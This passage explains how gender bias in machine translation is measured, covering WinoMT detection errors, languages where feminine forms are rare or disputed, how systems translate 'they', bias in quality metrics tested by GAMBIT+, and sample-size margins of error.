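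Random misreadings make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose the programs misread one gender in ten, in either direction. A system that uses masculine forms for 95% of people of unstated gender would then appear to use them for only 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). On sentences that state the gender, an accuracy of 95% would also look like 86%, and 70% would look like 66%, so a difference of 25 points would shrink to 20. Scores on minimal pairs are affected more because the programs have to read both translations correctly. If the misreadings were independent, a perfect system would appear to solve only 81% of the pairs.

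Other misreadings are systematic because they come from particular words. The program that matches English words to their translations can also pick the wrong person. If it matches "doctor" with "la enfermera" (the female nurse) in a sentence about a female doctor, WinoMT will count the translation as correct even if "doctor" was translated as "el doctor" (the male doctor).

| Translation | Why the gender is hard to read |
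|---|---|
| French "l'artiste", Italian "l'insegnante" (teacher) | Neither the noun nor the shortened article "l'" shows the gender |
| The Hebrew word for "baker" | The masculine and feminine forms look the same without vowel marks |
| Spanish "la guardia" for "the guard" | The noun is feminine but generally refers to the police |
| Russian "механика" for "mechanic" | This feminine noun means mechanics, the branch of physics |
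| Russian "врач" (doctor) | The noun is masculine, but speakers also use it for women |

In French, an article other than "l'" often shows whether a noun refers to a man or a woman. "Journaliste" can be either, but "la journaliste" is a woman. In November 2026, Manna and colleagues found that the article and the noun had the same gender in 97 to 100% of the translations they checked. They left phrases such as "l'artiste" out of their attention-head experiment.

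The Spanish and Russian mistranslations come from *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, which lists occupations that three systems all got wrong in at least 35% of the relevant sentences. Of the 39 entries for German, Spanish, French and Russian, 35 are women translated as men, which is consistent with systems defaulting to the masculine. The other four are men translated as women. The paper attributes two of these, the Spanish guard and the Russian mechanic, to a feminine word with another meaning, so an unexpected feminine result is worth checking by hand.

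### When the feminine form is rude or rare

Russian has a feminine word for "doctor", "врачиха", but Staliūnaitė and colleagues explain that it is considered rude. Speakers therefore use the masculine "врач" even for a woman, sometimes with a feminine verb, as in "врач сказала" (the doctor said). The verb correctly shows that the doctor is a woman, but a program that checks only the noun counts the translation as an error. If the source doesn't specify the doctor's gender, the same program counts "врач" as a choice of the masculine, although the feminine noun would be rude.

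Other Russian occupation names have no feminine form, or have several competing ones. *RuBia* (2024), a dataset for detecting bias in Russian language models, gives "doktorka" and "zhenshchina-doktor" (woman doctor) as feminine versions of "doktor". Some such forms are used only in certain social contexts, such as among feminist groups, and some people who worked on the dataset didn't know them. Missing and competing forms may partly explain why TowerPlus's gender accuracy was 51.4% in Russian but 86.9% in Spanish. Staliūnaitė and colleagues marked the affected occupations in WinoMT to account for these problems.

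Researchers can disagree about whether a noun has a feminine form. Stanovsky and colleagues list the French "soldat" (soldier) as a noun without one. *FairTranslate* rejects the general claim that some French occupations lack feminine forms, arguing that French has formed them easily since its earliest texts. A tester who agrees with Stanovsky and colleagues should excuse a masculine translation of a female soldier, while one who agrees with *FairTranslate* should count it as an error.

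### Translations with no detected gender

In March 2026, Manna and colleagues reported how often the programs found no gender in the Italian translations of WinoMT. The reasons include incoherent translations, people omitted from the translation, incorrectly matched words and the limits of the grammatical analysis. Gender accuracy counts these cases as errors. The last two rows of the table, calculated from the published figures, show the accuracy when these cases are counted differently.

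| | Llama2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gender detected | 9.4% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Accuracy if these count as errors (published) | 48.9% | 47.4% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy if these are left out | 54.0% | 52.8% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy if these all count as correct | 58.3% | 57.7% | 71.4% |

Excluding undetected cases raises TowerInstruct's lead over Llama2 from 9.7 to 13.2 points. TowerInstruct would stay ahead even if all of its undetected cases were wrong and all of Llama2's were right, but only by 58.6% to 58.3%. Llama2's lead over TowerBase is much less certain.

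These cases also limit Minimal Pair Accuracy, because a pair fails if the gender goes undetected in either sentence. At a rate of 12.8%, an otherwise perfect system would solve at most 87% of the pairs, and only 76% if the undetected cases occurred independently in the two sentences of each pair.

On ambiguous sentences, Prior Bias leaves out undetected cases. Manna and colleagues give no detection rate for the sentences with "they". If the rates above apply to those sentences, TowerInstruct's published masculine share of 75.2% could be as low as 65.6%, with all undetected forms feminine, or as high as 78.4%, with all of them masculine. Llama2's 85.3% could be between 77.3% and 86.7%. The two ranges overlap slightly, but only if nearly all of TowerInstruct's undetected forms were masculine and nearly all of Llama2's were feminine.

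Whether to leave out a translation depends on why the program found no gender in it. "L'insegnante" expresses neither gender, so it doesn't belong in a split between masculine and feminine forms. But if the program tends to miss rare feminine nouns, leaving them out makes the masculine default look stronger than it is. A tester can find out why by reading a sample of the translations in which the program found no gender.

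### How systems translate "they"

Prior Bias relies on "they" to leave one person's gender open, but a system may treat the word as plural. *FairTranslate* examined the French translations of 246 sentences in which "they" refers to one person with a stated occupation. The small model Gemma2-2B used a plural pronoun more than 80% of the time when "they" came long after the occupation, and about half the time when the two were close together. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B almost always used the plural, and Llama 3.3 70B did much the same without special instructions.

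The paper acknowledges that some of the English sentences can be read either way, but says most cannot. Other languages have the same problem. According to *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (2024), GPT-3 used the same Bengali plural pronoun for "They are a doctor" as for "They are doctors".

Reading "they" as plural doesn't necessarily distort the count. In "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair", the developer's gender remains open even if "they" means both people. The count is distorted if a system translates one person as a group. Some systems translated a single firefighter as "los bomberos", and a masculine plural is weaker evidence of a masculine default than "el bombero" would be.

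The sentence also stops being ambiguous if "they" is a non-binary person's pronoun. *FairTranslate* labels its "they" sentences as unambiguous and expects inclusive French forms such as "iel". When asked only for a translation, each of the four models used such forms in at most 5 of 806 sentences that called for them. Even when the instructions described the inclusive forms and asked for translations without gender bias, no model used them in more than 86.

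Commercial systems also mistranslated a neutral pronoun in the other direction. *What about em?* (2023) tested three of them on Danish, where "hen" is a gender-neutral singular pronoun. The systems translated "hen" as "he" in about 72% of cases and never as "they". The test had only 48 Danish sentences, divided among three pronouns.

These results suggest that systems rarely treat a neutral pronoun as information about a person's gender. Prior Bias is therefore probably a fair measure of their defaults, even though some readers would not find every sentence ambiguous. A tester can check this by also translating versions with no pronoun, such as "The mechanic completed the repair". If the share of masculine translations is about the same, "they" is not distorting the result.

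### Artificial test sentences

Stanovsky and colleagues warn that WinoMT's artificial sentences may introduce their own biases, and that developers could easily tune a system to a test set of this size. Artificial sentences make minimal pairs possible, which natural text rarely provides. But a system's score on sentences that always involve two people and one pronoun may not predict how it handles gender in emails or news reports.

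Language models can write more varied texts, but these also need checking. For *FairTranslate*, the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 wrote French sentences under human supervision. GPT-4o then translated them into English, and a person checked the translations. The English source sentences are therefore translations from French, which may make them easier to translate back into French.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) shows how flawed unchecked test sets can be. Three researchers with a background in Icelandic linguistics read samples from 12 Icelandic test sets for language models. In one machine-translated set, none of them found a valid example among 250. In another, fewer than 10% of the examples were valid. The sample from a set that people had translated and adapted to Iceland had no severely flawed examples. The paper also criticizes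 GAMBIT+, a test set about gender.

### Do quality metrics favor masculine translations?

Developers use automatic quality metrics to compare translation systems, so a metric that scores masculine forms higher could lead them to choose systems that default to the masculine. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias in metrics that grade a translation without a human reference.

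The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate GAMBIT's 9,805 ambiguous English texts into Turkish and Finnish, to provide two genderless source languages, and into 11 languages with grammatical gender. For each of the 11, the model first produced a translation in one gender, then changed only the gender in a separate session. They removed every text whose two versions were identical in any of these languages, which left 8,771 texts for each of the 33 language pairs.

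A fair metric should give both versions about the same score, but all ten metrics scored them differently. For COMETKiwi22, an established metric, the average difference was 0.010, on scores that ranged from 0.623 to 0.865.

That average ignores which version got the higher grade, so it would be above zero even for a metric that graded one version higher at random. The results by occupation are better evidence of bias because they show which form got the higher grade. The metrics favored masculine forms most for occupations such as ships' engineers and plumbers, and feminine forms most for occupations such as fashion models and midwives. The gaps were also much larger when masculine forms were favored. Averaged over the metrics, they were 15.4 to 18.0% for the ten occupations with the largest masculine advantage and 0.8 to 7.2% for the ten with the largest feminine advantage.

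Filandrianos and colleagues calculated these percentages by dividing each difference by the range of the metric's grades. For the metric UvA-MT, the average difference (0.131) is larger than the stated range (0.126), which is impossible if both figures describe the same grades. The discrepancy doesn't affect the direction of the preferences, but it makes their size hard to compare between metrics. It may also explain why English sources seemed to produce larger gaps than Turkish or Finnish ones for seven of the 11 target languages, since UvA-MT graded only translations from English.

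The gap also tended to grow with the share of words that differed between the two versions, although the relationship was very weak for some metrics. A system that correctly changes every article and adjective to the feminine could therefore lose more points than one that changes a single noun.

GAMBIT+ contains only ambiguous references. It doesn't show whether the same metrics would prefer a masculine translation when the source says "she".

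### Invented feminine forms in Icelandic

GAMBIT+ requires two translations that differ only in the gender of the occupation, and Ingimundarson and colleagues argue that Icelandic seldom allows this. Most Icelandic occupation nouns are masculine, and speakers use them for people of any gender. An earlier study they cite found that 381 of 394 occupation terms were masculine, eight feminine and five neuter.

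Claude produced feminine versions anyway. For "writer", it invented a feminine noun, "rithöfundarkonunnar". For "professor", it put the Icelandic for "Mr" and "Mrs" before the same noun, although modern Icelandic rarely uses these titles. For the operator of a nuclear power plant, it invented a word, used it in both versions and added "(fem.)" to one. Regardless of gender, it also mistranslated "prompter", the person who reminds actors of their lines.

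A metric should give an invented word a low grade, so some of the apparent bias against feminine forms in Icelandic may be justified. Icelandic had one of the three largest average gaps for every source language, but the gap for Arabic was about as large, and there is no comparable criticism of the Arabic texts. Icelandic also accounts for only three of the 33 language pairs, so it can't by itself explain the overall preference for masculine forms.

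Filandrianos and colleagues checked a tenth of their data with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged whether the two versions in each pair differed only in gender. The share that passed ranged from 86.75% in Icelandic to 98.38% in Portuguese. The researchers also read about 100 of the rejected pairs, found most of them acceptable, and concluded that the true quality was probably higher than these figures. Ingimundarson and colleagues believe that for Icelandic it is lower. The check would miss an occupation mistranslated the same way in both versions, because the two would still differ only in gender.

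The critique gives examples of faulty Icelandic texts from GAMBIT+ but doesn't count how many of the texts are faulty. The researchers who wrote it say that this would take a more rigorous evaluation.

### Sample size and repeated occupations

Even with perfect texts and perfect detection, a score depends partly on which sentences happen to be in the test. For a share p measured on n independent sentences, the 95% margin of error is about:

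margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The original WinoMT has 240 sentences with "they". If a system uses masculine forms in 75% of them, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points either way. For the same rate on the 1,582 sentences with "they" that Manna and colleagues used in November, the margin is 2.1 points. The same formula gives the margin for gender accuracy.

The true uncertainty is larger because the sentences are not independent. A test may contain dozens of sentences about mechanics, and a system that translates one mechanic as a man will probably do the same with the next. In the March experiment, for example, Llama2 and TowerBase never used the Italian feminine "la meccanica". Another sentence about a mechanic therefore adds much less information than one about a new occupation.

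Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of sentences per occupation, and r measures how similar the results are within an occupation, from 0 (no more alike than results from different occupations) to 1 (always the same). The table assumes 1,582 sentences spread evenly over 40 occupations and a masculine share of 75%.

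| Similarity within an occupation (r) | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,582 | 2.1 points |
| 0.1 | about 326 | 4.7 points |
| 0.3 | about 126 | 7.6 points |
| 1 | 40 | 13.4 points |

If r is 1, the test effectively has only 40 observations, one per occupation. In practice r may well be high, since the systems tested on GAMBIT gave most occupations the same gender in every text. Adding sentences about the same occupations would then help little, and adding new occupations would help more.

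The main comparison, between GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, still holds after this correction. Their masculine shares in Spanish were 73.4% and 92.8%, a difference of 19.4 points, and the margin for that difference is about 9 points when r is 0.3. TowerPlus's increase of 5.4 points over Gemma2 would be within the margin in Spanish alone, but the share rose in all four languages.

The margin of error accounts only for which sentences were chosen. TowerInstruct solved 36.7% of the Italian minimal pairs in March and 33.3% in November, although both tests used almost the same number of pairs from WinoMT. Some detail of the set-up probably caused the difference, so a gap of three or four points between two separate studies is weak evidence that one system is better than another.
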